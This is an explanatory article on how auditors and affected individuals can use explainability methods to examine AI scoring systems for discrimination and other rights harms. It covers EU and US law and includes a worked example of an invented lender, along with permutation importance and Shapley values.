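# Explainability methods for auditing AI systems' impact on human rights

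## Audits, explanations and the rights at stake

Explainability methods are techniques for describing how an AI system reaches its results. Most research on them has served data scientists who want to improve their own models, according to *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), a report from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE). But lenders, employers, courts and welfare offices now use AI systems to score people. That has created two other audiences, auditors and the people scored, and an explanation that is good for one can be poor for the other. Auditors must judge whether a system respects people's rights, so they need to know how it treats everyone it scores. Someone refused a loan or a benefit wants to know why, and what to do about it.

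### What a legal audit is and who carries it out

An audit is a systematic, independent check of something against a standard fixed in advance. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) sorts AI audits by that standard, following a scheme from *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2024). An ethical audit compares a system with a set of principles, and a technical audit compares it with benchmarks for qualities such as accuracy or robustness. A legal audit compares it with the law, which may be a single statute on discrimination or data protection, or a broad one such as the European Union's AI Act. The categories overlap in practice. A legal audit for discrimination usually needs technical measurements, because auditors must measure a difference in treatment before they can judge it.

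Auditors also differ in what they examine. Some give a system test cases and study its outputs, an approach that Verma and colleagues, again drawing on Mökander, consider well suited to gathering evidence of unlawful discrimination. Others examine how the organisation behind the system manages data, keeps logs and assigns responsibility. Explainability methods mainly help auditors study the system itself.

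Authors usually distinguish between first-, second- and third-party audits, but they draw the lines in different places. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) includes audits by another team in the same company, or by a customer, in the second-party category. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) reserves the term for audits by hired contractors, such as the large consulting firms. *AI auditing* (2024) uses a simpler test, which counts anyone with a contract with the audited organisation as an internal auditor. By that test, even the "independent auditors" that the EU's Digital Services Act requires for large online platforms are internal.

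The contract test is probably the most useful one for rights audits, because both access and conflicts of interest tend to come with the contract. Internal auditors can ask for almost anything, but they may have reasons not to expose weaknesses, and their results rarely reach the public. External auditors choose their own targets and often struggle to get the information they need. They include:

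- regulators, and equality bodies (public agencies that enforce or promote discrimination law)
- experts who give evidence in court
- academics, campaign groups and journalists

Not everyone agrees that the last of these groups performs "audits". *Outsider Oversight* (2022) notes that work by journalists, academics and non-profits is not conventionally counted as auditing, although it is important in exposing faulty systems. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) points out that journalists tend to call their work "analyses" or "investigations", even though researchers cite those investigations as exemplary audits.

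The best-known case is a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The vendor kept the formula secret, so the journalists compared scores with whether defendants later reoffended. Among those who did not, the tool had labelled Black defendants high-risk about twice as often as white defendants. The vendor disputed the charge of bias. The journalists found this difference without seeing the model, but outsiders still could not examine how the tool had arrived at any given score.

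An audit also differs from an impact assessment, in which an organisation sets out, before it uses a system, what harm the system might do and how to limit it. Timing only partly separates the two, since the AI Act requires checks on high-risk systems before they reach the market and monitoring afterwards. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* gives two clearer differences: most proposals for impact assessments have the organisation assess itself, and an effective external audit has to reach a determination, such as pass or fail, that other people can act on. A later audit can also test an impact assessment's predictions against what the system did.

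### Scoring models and their explanations

A scoring model turns several pieces of information about a person, such as income and postcode, into one number. Each piece is called an input, or a "feature" in the technical literature. The simplest scoring model multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. In lending, applicants at or above the threshold get the loan. A person sometimes picks the weights, but more often a computer calculates them from past cases, such as records of which borrowers repaid.

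Some models are readable by design, such as a short weighted sum or a small decision tree, which sorts people through a series of yes-or-no questions. Anyone who can see such a model can follow how it reaches a result. But Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) observe in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* that a decision tree is self-explanatory only while it is small enough for a human to take in. A neural network, which passes inputs through layers of calculation, can contain an enormous number of weights, and reading them one by one reveals nothing useful even in basic examples.

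A model of that sort needs an explanation added afterwards. One common way is to fit a small, readable model to the large model's outputs and read that instead. The small model is a description of the large one, and it can be wrong. Fresz and colleagues warn that several of the most popular methods, which work by sampling a model's responses, do not guarantee that the explanation matches the model. How closely an explanation matches what the model does is called its faithfulness.

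Explanations also differ in what they cover. An individual explanation describes why a model gave one person a particular result; Fresz and colleagues give the example of a loan refused because of a low income. A system-level explanation describes how the model behaves across a whole population, for example that every applicant with an income above €100,000 gets a loan. Technical authors call these "local" and "global" explanations.

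Fresz and colleagues argue that the kind of explanation the law calls for depends on whether the legal question concerns a single decision or the entire model. A rejected borrower who asks for reasons needs at least an individual explanation, while somebody checking whether a product is safe may need a system-level one. In work on software requirements, *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) similarly concludes that forensic and compliance uses need explanations that cover the whole model and reflect how it really works. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) finds both kinds in the AI Act. It treats the technical documentation that developers prepare in advance as system-level and the explanations that people can request after a decision as individual.

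An explanation of an individual decision needs to be useful to the person affected as well as faithful. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) follows the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale in arguing that an accurate list of the inputs behind a decision can still be of little help to someone who cannot use it to challenge the decision or get a mistake corrected.

### What an auditor can see

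An auditor with query access can only submit cases and see the results, while one with model access can also examine the model, including its weights and the intermediate values a neural network computes on its way to a result. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) call these "black-box" and "white-box" access, terms from software testing, with degrees of "grey-box" access in between. They add a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, for material about how developers built and deployed the system: training data, documentation, source code and internal test results.

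Researchers disagree about how much of this an audit needs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least query access, partly because the answers show how the system would behave in practice. Casper and colleagues think query access is not enough. Auditors cannot try every possible input, so their findings depend on which cases they think of. A developer who knows the test can adjust the model's behaviour on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. A system can also pass simple statistical tests for non-discrimination while its reasoning remains biased.

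In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) built 1,650 small models on synthetic data, each with a gap of known size between two groups' average predictions. They trained auditing programs to estimate the gap, varying how much of each model the program could see, how many queries it had (from 4 to 100) and how large the program was. Extra queries and larger programs mattered more than access to the model's internals. But that access was decisive in a different task, catching a developer who reports the model's answer to some other case in place of the real one.

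The models in these tests had only five inputs, so I would not expect the exact trade-offs to carry over to a bank's system.

The broad pattern is still plausible, because a gap between groups shows up in a model's outputs, which queries reveal. Explaining why the gap exists is harder, and Goyal and colleagues did not test that.

### Discrimination and the other rights

Discrimination law forbids unjustified differences in treatment based on protected characteristics, such as sex, ethnicity or disability. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of such a characteristic, as when a lender deducts points from applicants because they are women. Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage and whoever applies the rule cannot justify it. It does not require bad intent. The roughly equivalent US terms are "disparate treatment"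 for direct discrimination and "disparate impact" for indirect discrimination.

A disparity is a measured difference between groups in scores, decisions or errors, before any judgment on whether it is lawful. It becomes indirect discrimination when it lacks justification. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the question in hiring is whether a screening tool measures what the job requires, and that this old question applies to a machine that scores résumés as much as to any earlier test.

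The usual US test for the size of a disparity is the four-fifths rule, which comes from 1978 employment guidelines that were still in the 2024 edition of the federal regulations (EEOC, 2024). Federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group. Under the guidelines, a smaller difference can also count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers.

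The four-fifths rule lost its official standing during 2026. In June, the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* announced an opinion that the guidelines had pressured employers into racial discrimination. In December, the EEOC approved a final rule rescinding them, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). The Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) stresses that liability for disparate impact remains without the guidelines. The four-fifths ratio is still a useful calculation, though it was never a legal test for credit.

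Other rights are at stake too. A system that gathers or infers personal details can intrude on privacy. Procedures are less fair when people cannot find out or challenge the basis of a decision, as with the secret COMPAS formula. Governments have used AI to look for fraud in social services, where a false alarm can deprive someone of benefits they are entitled to under the right to social security. Automated moderation on online platforms can restrict expression by removing lawful posts. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) links opaque systems to equal treatment before the law, which the Universal Declaration of Human Rights guarantees, and treats access to reasons as a safeguard for other rights. Comparing approval rates between groups will do little for someone who was refused the reasons for a decision.

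### A lender with three inputs

A small invented lender makes these distinctions concrete. It scores each applicant as follows:

score = 2 × income + years in job − 3 if the applicant lives in a listed district

Income is measured in tens of thousands a year, and the lender approves anyone with 12 points or more. Applicants come from two equally large groups, A and B, which differ in a protected characteristic such as ethnicity. In group A, income is equally likely to be 4 or 6, and 10% of applicants live in a listed district. In group B, income is equally likely to be 3.5 or 5.5, and 50% of applicants live in a listed district. In both groups, applicants are equally likely to have spent 1 or 7 years in their job. Within each group, income, address and years in the job are independent of one another.

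Each row below covers a quarter of the group in question.

| Group | Income | Years in job | Score outside listed districts | Score in a listed district | Share of row approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 9, refused | 6, refused | 0% |
| A | 4 | 7 | 15, approved | 12, approved | 100% |
| A | 6 | 1 | 13, approved | 10, refused | 90% |
| A | 6 | 7 | 19, approved | 16, approved | 100% |
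| B | 3.5 | 1 | 8, refused | 5, refused | 0% |
| B | 3.5 | 7 | 14, approved | 11, refused | 50% |
| B | 5.5 | 1 | 12, approved | 9, refused | 50% |
| B | 5.5 | 7 | 18, approved | 15, approved | 100% |

Averaging the four rows for each group gives an approval rate of 72.5% for A and 50% for B. The ratio of B's rate to A's is 0.69, which is below four-fifths. B's rate would have to be 58% to reach four-fifths of A's.

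This model is readable by design, and group membership is not one of its inputs. The case is one of possible indirect discrimination, unless the lender chose the listed districts with group B in mind, which the formula cannot show. The district is a proxy, an input that is not a protected characteristic but carries information about one. Five out of six applicants from listed districts belong to group B. An auditor with query access could work out the scoring rule by submitting invented applicants, but would not learn that figure, because it depends on who applies and where they live.

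The auditor wants to know why this lender's approval rate is 22.5 percentage points lower for group B. Group B's members earn less on average and more often live in listed districts, so the auditor needs to determine how much of the gap each input accounts for, and then whether the lender can justify using it.

One refused applicant belongs to group B, has an income of 5.5 and one year in her job, and lives in a listed district. She scored 9. She wants to know why the lender turned her down and what would have to change for it to approve her.

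## What the law asks of auditors and promises to individuals

The refused applicant in the lender example can ask for reasons because the decision was about her, even if she does not suspect discrimination. An auditor has no such general right and needs a statute, a contract or a court order to get access. The laws that help the applicant are therefore very different from those that let someone examine the lender as a whole.

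### Reasons under EU data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people find out what personal data an organisation holds about them. For decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, Article 15(1)(h) also requires the organisation to supply "meaningful information about the logic involved". The rule can still apply when a lender buys its credit scores from another company. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

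Lawyers long disagreed about whether Article 15 entitled people to an explanation of their own result or only to a general description of the system. The leading authority is now the Court of Justice's 2025 judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer (CK) a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment had rated her credit standing too low. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that suggested very good credit, which made the refusal harder to understand.

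A court in Vienna asked an expert what the company ought to disclose. The expert's list included the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and a year's worth of scores calculated by the same rule, so that CK could check her own result.

The Court of Justice chose a different standard, holding that CK had a right to an explanation of both how the mechanism worked and its result. The company had to describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" in a way that let her understand which of her personal data it had used. A complex formula or an account of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. Technical authors call this a counterfactual explanation.

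The words "actually applied" in effect require explanations to be faithful, although the Court did not specify how to test this. It held that Dun & Bradstreet must explain any difference between the score it sent CK and the profile that led to the refusal.

A company cannot withhold information just by calling it a trade secret. It has to give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The Court ruled out an Austrian provision that normally denied access when a trade secret was at risk. The same procedure applies to other people's data, so a judge could see the comparison scores that the expert wanted without CK seeing them.

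The invented lender could probably satisfy this standard in a few lines. It would tell the applicant that it used her income, her years in the job and her address, that she scored 9, and that it approves people with 12 or more. It could add that she would have reached 12 with an address outside the listed districts, an income of 7, or four years in her job. She would then know that her address had lost her the loan, but not that the district rule mainly affects group B.

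### The AI Act's right to explanation

The AI Act gives people a further right, set out in *Article 86* (European Commission, consolidated text of July 2026). It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from a high-risk system, the Act's category for uses such as credit scoring, recruitment and public benefits. Critical infrastructure is the only listed area excluded. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

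The request goes to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, even if another company built it. The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Other EU or national laws can create exceptions. Article 86 has no trade secret procedure, and it is uncertain whether courts will apply the one from the Dun & Bradstreet case.

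Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. It will probably be used mainly when a human made the final decision, since the GDPR right is limited to decisions without meaningful human involvement. A recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86* refers to decisions "based mainly upon" a system's output. That would cover decisions by a loan officer who nearly always follows the score, but might not cover those by an officer who gives it little weight, and the applicant cannot easily tell how much the officer relied on it. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the information people receive under Article 86 must enable them to challenge the decision effectively.

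The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponing until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify credit scoring and similar uses as high-risk. It did not postpone Article 86, which has formally applied since August 2026. But the right it grants depends on a system being high-risk, so it probably has little practical effect until the classification rules apply.

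### Notices of refusal in the United States

In the United States, consumers can learn why a lender turned them down without invoking a data protection right. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require the lender to notify them, generally within 30 days. The notice must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report and disclose any credit score it used.

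The law requires little explanation. The official commentary on Regulation B allows a lender to give "length of residence" as a reason without saying whether the period was too short or why it mattered, and suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to disclose its formula, weights or threshold. However, the reasons must be factors the model actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason.

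The commentary accepts more than one way of identifying the principal reasons. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each input with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark. It then reports the inputs on which she fell furthest short. For the applicant with 9 points, the two methods give these results:

| Input | Her points | Average of all applicants | Her shortfall | Average of applicants scoring exactly 12 | Her shortfall |
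|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 11 | 9.5 | None | 10.5 | None |
| Years in job | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Listed district | −3 | −0.9 | 2.1 | −0.5 | 2.5 |

The first method identifies her short time in the job as the main reason for the refusal, and the second identifies her address. Both answers describe the same model correctly. This matters to an auditor who collects refusal notices as evidence, because a lender using the first method would seem to rely less on the district than one using the second.

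### What authorities can examine under the AI Act

Article 11 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, to prepare technical documentation before the system goes on the market. The documentation must show that the system complies with the Act and give authorities the clear, comprehensive information they need to assess compliance. Smaller companies may use a simplified version.

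Annex IV requires the provider to describe the system's general logic, the main design choices and assumptions, what the system optimises for, and the relevance of its different parameters. The provider must also describe the training data, report how it tested for potentially discriminatory effects, and state how accurate the system is for the particular groups on which it is meant to be used.

This is a good start for an auditor, because the "relevance" of parameters is close to influence, meaning how much the output changes when an input changes. But Annex IV does not require disparity attribution, which divides a gap between groups into the amounts each input accounts for. The invented lender's supplier could record that a listed district lowers an applicant's score by three points, and report accuracy separately for groups A and B, without working out how much the district contributes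 to the 22.5-point gap in approvals.

The file goes to market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that check whether products comply with EU rules. For AI systems that banks use in their financial services, this will normally be the financial supervisor. Article 74 gives these authorities full access to the documentation and to the provider's training, validation and testing data, remotely where appropriate. They can get source code only if they give reasons, need the code to assess compliance, and have already exhausted other checks or found them insufficient.

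Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights rely on Article 77 to obtain documentation. The original text let them request it themselves and inform the market surveillance authority of the request. Under the 2026 amendments, they request it from that authority, which must provide it without undue delay and obtain it from the provider or deployer where necessary. The European Parliament and Council state in the recitals that equality bodies keep any direct powers they have under other laws. Under Article 77, however, bodies with expertise in discrimination law now have to go through an intermediary to get evidence from companies.

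If documents don't settle the matter, *Article 77* allows a rights authority to make a reasoned request for technical testing of a high-risk system. The market surveillance authority must organise the tests within a reasonable time and involve the body that requested them. This power is probably the most useful one for applying explainability methods, since it could let an equality body examine the system itself. The rights authority must keep what it obtains confidential.

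The amendments also gave new powers to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the largest AI models. It alone now supervises many systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI systems within very large online platforms and search engines. It can order companies to give it access to these systems and explain them, and it can appoint independent auditors. A company that ignores certain binding decisions risks a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. Credit systems from financial institutions mostly stay with national supervisors.

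### Fundamental rights impact assessments

Providers cannot foresee everything that a customer will do with their system. Article 27 therefore requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they start using it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, these deployers include public bodies and private companies that provide public services. The duty also covers organisations that use AI to assess creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. The invented lender would have to do this assessment if it operated in the EU and its scoring model counted as AI.

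The assessment describes how the deployer will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups it is likely to affect, and what specific harm it might do them. It must also cover human oversight and what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority. Public authorities must also enter a summary in an EU database, but Article 27 does not require a private lender to publish any of the assessment or show it to applicants.

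Deployers must comply from 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, a notice of 16 November 2026, invites comments on a draft questionnaire until 15 January 2027. The AI Office wrote the questionnaire with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. Deployers will have to use it once it is final. A separate call for organisations to test the draft on one of their own systems closed on 4 December 2026.

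### Gaps in the European timetable

The AI Act's duty to prepare documentation starts on 2 December 2027 for credit scoring, recruitment and the other listed uses, so an auditor who asks an EU lender for this documentation before then may find none. Even then, the Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market or in use, unless their design changes significantly after that date. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

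A lender that leaves an old scoring model unchanged could therefore avoid these duties for years. The wording of the exemption might also leave its customers without a claim under Article 86. They would keep their rights under the GDPR, which has no such exemption, and discrimination law would still apply to the lender.

Auditors cannot measure a disparity without knowing who belongs to which group, and the GDPR restricts the use of data on ethnicity, health, religion and certain other matters. The new Article 4a, which already applies, permits providers and deployers to use such data to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also keep the sensitive data secure, delete it afterwards and record why they needed it.

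Article 4a forbids them to pass the data to other parties or let other parties access it. On a strict reading, this bars an outside auditor from seeing the data. The lender would have to compare the groups itself and give the auditor the totals, which the auditor could not check against individual records.

### Audits that the law requires

The AI Act gives authorities the power to examine a system, and two other laws require regular examinations. One of them, the EU's Digital Services Act, applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess systemic risks every year, including risks to fundamental rights from their recommendation and moderation systems, and take steps to reduce them. They must also pay for an independent audit at least once a year.

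The auditors may access all relevant data and premises, and the platform must answer their questions. They give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. The platform publishes the report but may remove confidential material. Regulators can separately require the platform to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms. Since the 2026 amendments, the platform's risk assessments and audits are the starting point for examining its AI systems under the AI Act.

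New York City's Local Law 144 is narrower and more numerical. It covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer must notify candidates at least ten business days before using it and tell them which qualifications or characteristics it will assess. The law does not give candidates a right to the reasons for a rejection.

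The New York audit centers on an impact ratio, which compares selection rates in the same way as the four-fifths rule. The auditor calculates it by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, but the law does not require it for age or disability. Because the law sets no minimum ratio, Local Law 144 would let an employer with the invented lender's ratio of 0.69 publish it and keep using the tool. The published figure would also not show which input caused the gap.

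### Disparate impact in the United States at the end of 2026

A low impact ratio matters less to federal agencies than it did two years ago. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to deprioritise enforcing disparate-impact rules. In 2026 the Department of Justice issued an opinion against the federal employment guidelines, and the EEOC repealed them.

Neither step changed the underlying statutes, so workers and tenants can still sue over disparate impact. Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that people can bring such claims over housing. Claims over credit are less secure, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not expressly mention disparate impact, and in November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to remove it from Regulation B. An auditor of a US lender should check the current text of that rule before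 treating a disparity as evidence of a federal violation.

States have their own laws. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest. The attorney general alleged, among other things, that Earnest's model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by using the average loan default rate at the college they had attended. That input is a proxy much like the invented lender's listed districts. In the near future, private claimants, state officials and cautious companies are more likely than federal regulators to commission explanations of a disparity in the United States.

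### Do individual rights protect anyone else?

If the harm is a pattern across thousands of decisions, giving each person a right to ask about the decision made about them may be the wrong tool. Edwards and Veale (2018) make the best-known case for this view in *Enslaving the Algorithm*.

Their first objection is the burden on the person. Requests for personal data take time and persistence, and the authors observe that mainly journalists and insiders who know how a company organises its data use them effectively. They expected even fewer people to use a right to explanation. They also doubt that an explanation would help much in a challenge. Most bias is inadvertent, so the inputs and weights may look harmless, and the discrimination may become visible only when someone looks at everyone the system has scored. The answer will also often come too late for the person who was refused.

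Edwards and Veale compare the likely result with online consent, which began as a privacy protection and became a box that people tick without reading. They warn of a "transparency fallacy", in which a right that is hard to use can create the impression that the problem has been dealt with. They would keep individual rights but put more effort into impact assessments, certification, complaints by organisations on behalf of groups, and secure facilities where outsiders could examine models and data. They are still wary of certification, because a certifier that depends on its members' fees has reason not to punish them.

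In the Dun & Bradstreet case, an Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, but more than five years later she was still trying to get an explanation for the refusal of a €10-a-month contract. Her persistence did produce a ruling that binds courts across the EU, including on trade secrets, and that other people can now rely on. Individual claims can therefore change the rules for everyone, but they are much less likely to reveal how a model treats people overall, because a claimant who wins an explanation sees only her own case.

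The GDPR provides for both individual rights and scrutiny of the whole system. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments Under the GDPR*, Kaminski and Malgieri (2021) see the data protection impact assessment as the link between the two. An organisation must carry one out before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Kaminski and Malgieri propose that organisations use the assessment to produce "multi-layered explanations", and they regard it as a safeguard for individuals as well as a form of oversight.

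For the invented lender, one assessment could support explanations at system, group and individual level. To complete it properly, the lender would have to set out its scoring rule and threshold, compare results for groups A and B, and find that the district rule disadvantages B more. It could also decide in advance how to select the reasons it gives to refused applicants. If one of them asked for an explanation, the lender could base its answer on the same document that the regulator sees, which would make any contradiction between the answer and the document easier to spot.

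Edwards and Veale had already pointed out that this plan is weak because these assessments are meant for builders and regulators, and the GDPR does not require organisations to publish them. The AI Act now lets deployers reuse parts of a data protection assessment in the one on fundamental rights, but it does not guarantee that the group comparison reaches the people in the group. Unless a regulator or court orders disclosure, that depends on the organisation that wrote the assessment, which may not want to share unfavourable findings.

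### What each audience needs

The table compares the person who wants reasons with the two kinds of auditor that the law equips best. Journalists and campaign groups ask much the same questions as a public authority, but usually have only published material, query access and what people choose to share with them.

| | Person refused | Public authority | Auditor under contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Why did I get this result, and what would have changed it? | Does the system harm people's rights, and if so whose? | Does the system meet the standard that the law or contract sets? |
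| Scope | One decision | Everyone the system scores, compared by group | Everyone within the terms of the audit |
| Access | Their own data and an explanation | Documentation, data and tests; source code as a last resort | Whatever the law or contract grants, often including the model |
| Detail | The inputs that mattered, in plain language | Results by group, the influence of each input, and how much of any disparity each accounts for | The same, with enough on method for another auditor to repeat the work |
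| Confidentiality | A court or authority may withhold trade secrets and other people's data | Sees protected material and must keep it confidential | Sees protected material; the published report may omit it |
| Action that follows | Correct an error, contest the decision or apply again | Order changes, impose a penalty or support a discrimination claim | Give an opinion and recommend changes |

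## Measuring what the whole system responds to

Auditors who can run a system usually start by measuring how much each input influences its results. The weights in a formula are a poor guide to this, even when an auditor can see them. The invented lender's largest weight is the 3 points it deducts for living in a listed district, but the deduction doesn't affect the 70% of applicants who live elsewhere. Its smallest weight is the 1 point it adds for each year in the job, yet applicants with seven years get 6 more points than those with one.

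Influence therefore depends on who applies as well as on the formula. Real models can have hundreds of inputs and no formula short enough to read, so auditors measure influence by submitting cases and comparing the results. The main methods measure slightly different things, and most can mislead when inputs are correlated (tend to vary together), as age and work experience are. None of them measures how much each input contributes to a gap between groups, which requires disparity attribution.

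### Shuffling one input

Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy depends on an input. The auditor takes records with known outcomes, such as past borrowers who did or did not repay, and calculates the model's average error. The auditor then shuffles one input, so that each person gets somebody else's income, for example, and calculates the error again:

importance = average error after shuffling − average error before shuffling

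*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) mainly uses a ratio of the two errors instead. A ratio of 1 means the model does not rely on the input, and a ratio of 2 means shuffling the input doubles the model's error.

If an input moves many people's scores without making them more accurate, its permutation importance will be low. An auditor who wants to detect such an input, or who has no outcome data, can count how many decisions change when the input is shuffled. Shuffling years in the job among all the lender's applicants changes 26% of decisions on average, shuffling income changes 24%, and shuffling the district changes 17%.

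When inputs are correlated, shuffling one of them creates people who don't exist. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy. If an auditor shuffles the pregnancy values, the model has to score pregnant men as often as pregnant women. Its training data contains no pregnant men, so its scores for them are extrapolations.

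Hooker and Mentch tested how correlated inputs affect rankings produced by shuffling, using simulated data with ten inputs whose true effects they knew. They trained neural networks and random forests, which average many decision trees. When two of the inputs were strongly correlated, shuffling ranked both of them above three others with the same true effect, and often above one with an effect 20% larger. Simple linear models kept the correct ranking. The error comes from combining correlated inputs with a flexible model, which is what an auditor will usually face.

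One remedy is to shuffle an input only among similar people, for example by swapping incomes between applicants with the same occupation. *TRIP* (2025), which introduces a statistical test for detecting extrapolation, suggests this "conditional" shuffling when the test finds a problem. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (Zhu and Apley, 2025) objects that it can greatly understate the importance of correlated inputs, because people who match on one input nearly match on the other, so swapping values between them changes little. In the paper's linear example, a correlation of 0.9 cuts an input's measured importance to 19% of what it would be without the correlation, although its weight in the formula is the same.

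In a rights audit, understating a feature's importance is probably worse than overstating it. An auditor could dismiss postcode if it scores low because income contains much of the same information, whereas an exaggerated score would at least prompt a closer look.

Permutation importance also describes only one model, and other models may predict about as well while relying on different inputs. Fisher and colleagues therefore calculate the highest and lowest reliance on an input among all models of a given type that are nearly as accurate as a chosen benchmark. If at least one of these models barely relied on postcode, a lender would find it hard to argue that accurate prediction requires it.

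They applied the idea to COMPAS, a reoffending risk score whose formula is secret, by studying models that predicted its scores reasonably well. They concluded that race, sex and their possible proxies were probably not the dominant factors. This conclusion assumes that at least one of the models relied on those inputs as much as COMPAS did. It is compatible with ProPublica's finding that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants, because error rates can differ between groups even if race has little influence on the score.

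### Averaging each person's contributions

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. Applied to a model, they divide the difference between one person's score and the average score among that person's inputs. The calculation starts from the average score and reveals the person's inputs one at a time, recording how the expected score changes at each step. The order can affect the result, so the calculation covers every possible order:

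contribution of an input = average, over all orders, of (expected score after revealing it − expected score before)

The inputs' contributions to a person's score add up exactly to the difference between that score and the average, so they explain an individual result. To describe the whole system, auditors average the size of each input's contributions across everyone, ignoring plus and minus signs because the contributions would otherwise cancel out to zero.

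The lender's formula is a simple sum, so each input's contribution is the applicant's points for that input minus the average points for it. Applicants average 4 points for years in the job. Someone with seven years is 3 points above that, and someone with one year is 3 below, so the average contribution, ignoring sign, is 3.0 points. The average for income is 2.0 points. For the district, 30% of applicants are 2.1 points below the average and the other 70% are 0.9 above it, so the average contribution is 1.26 points.

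The district ranks last on this measure, as it did with shuffling. An auditor who examined only the top-ranked inputs would skip the only one for which five out of six people affected belong to group B.

Three inputs have six possible orders, but fifteen have more than a trillion, so software usually relies on shortcuts. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) introduced one that calculates exact values for models built from decision trees. *Explainable AI for EU AI Act compliance audits*, by Damen, Wiersma and colleagues, demonstrates SHAP, the best-known family of tools, for internal auditors on a model that predicts loan defaults. Its system-level chart shows a dot for every borrower, which preserves the variation that an average hides.

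Correlated inputs cause a problem here because "expected score" has two possible meanings. The marginal version fills in the unrevealed inputs with values from randomly chosen people, which can again create impossible combinations. The conditional version uses values from people who match the person on the inputs revealed so far, which keeps the combinations realistic but can give credit to an input that the model ignores.

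In an example from Zhu and Apley, two inputs have a correlation of 0.9, and the score depends only on the first. The average squared contribution should be 1 for the first input and 0 for the second, but the conditional version gives about 0.39 and 0.20. An auditor using that version could report that a model relies on nationality when the model doesn't use it.

Guidance for auditors is inconsistent about whether SHAP assumes independent inputs. Damen and colleagues list it as a technique that does not, but *Annexe 3*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, warns that its sampling does. The confusion may arise because, by Zhu and Apley's account, an influential early paper on SHAP defined the conditional version but mostly calculated the marginal one. An audit report that includes Shapley values should therefore state which version the auditor used.

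### Drawing a curve for one input

A ranking does not show whether a higher income helps or hurts, or at what point it stops mattering. A partial dependence curve does. The auditor gives everyone in the data the same value for one input, leaves their other inputs alone and averages the results, then repeats this for other values:

partial dependence at value x = average result when everyone has value x

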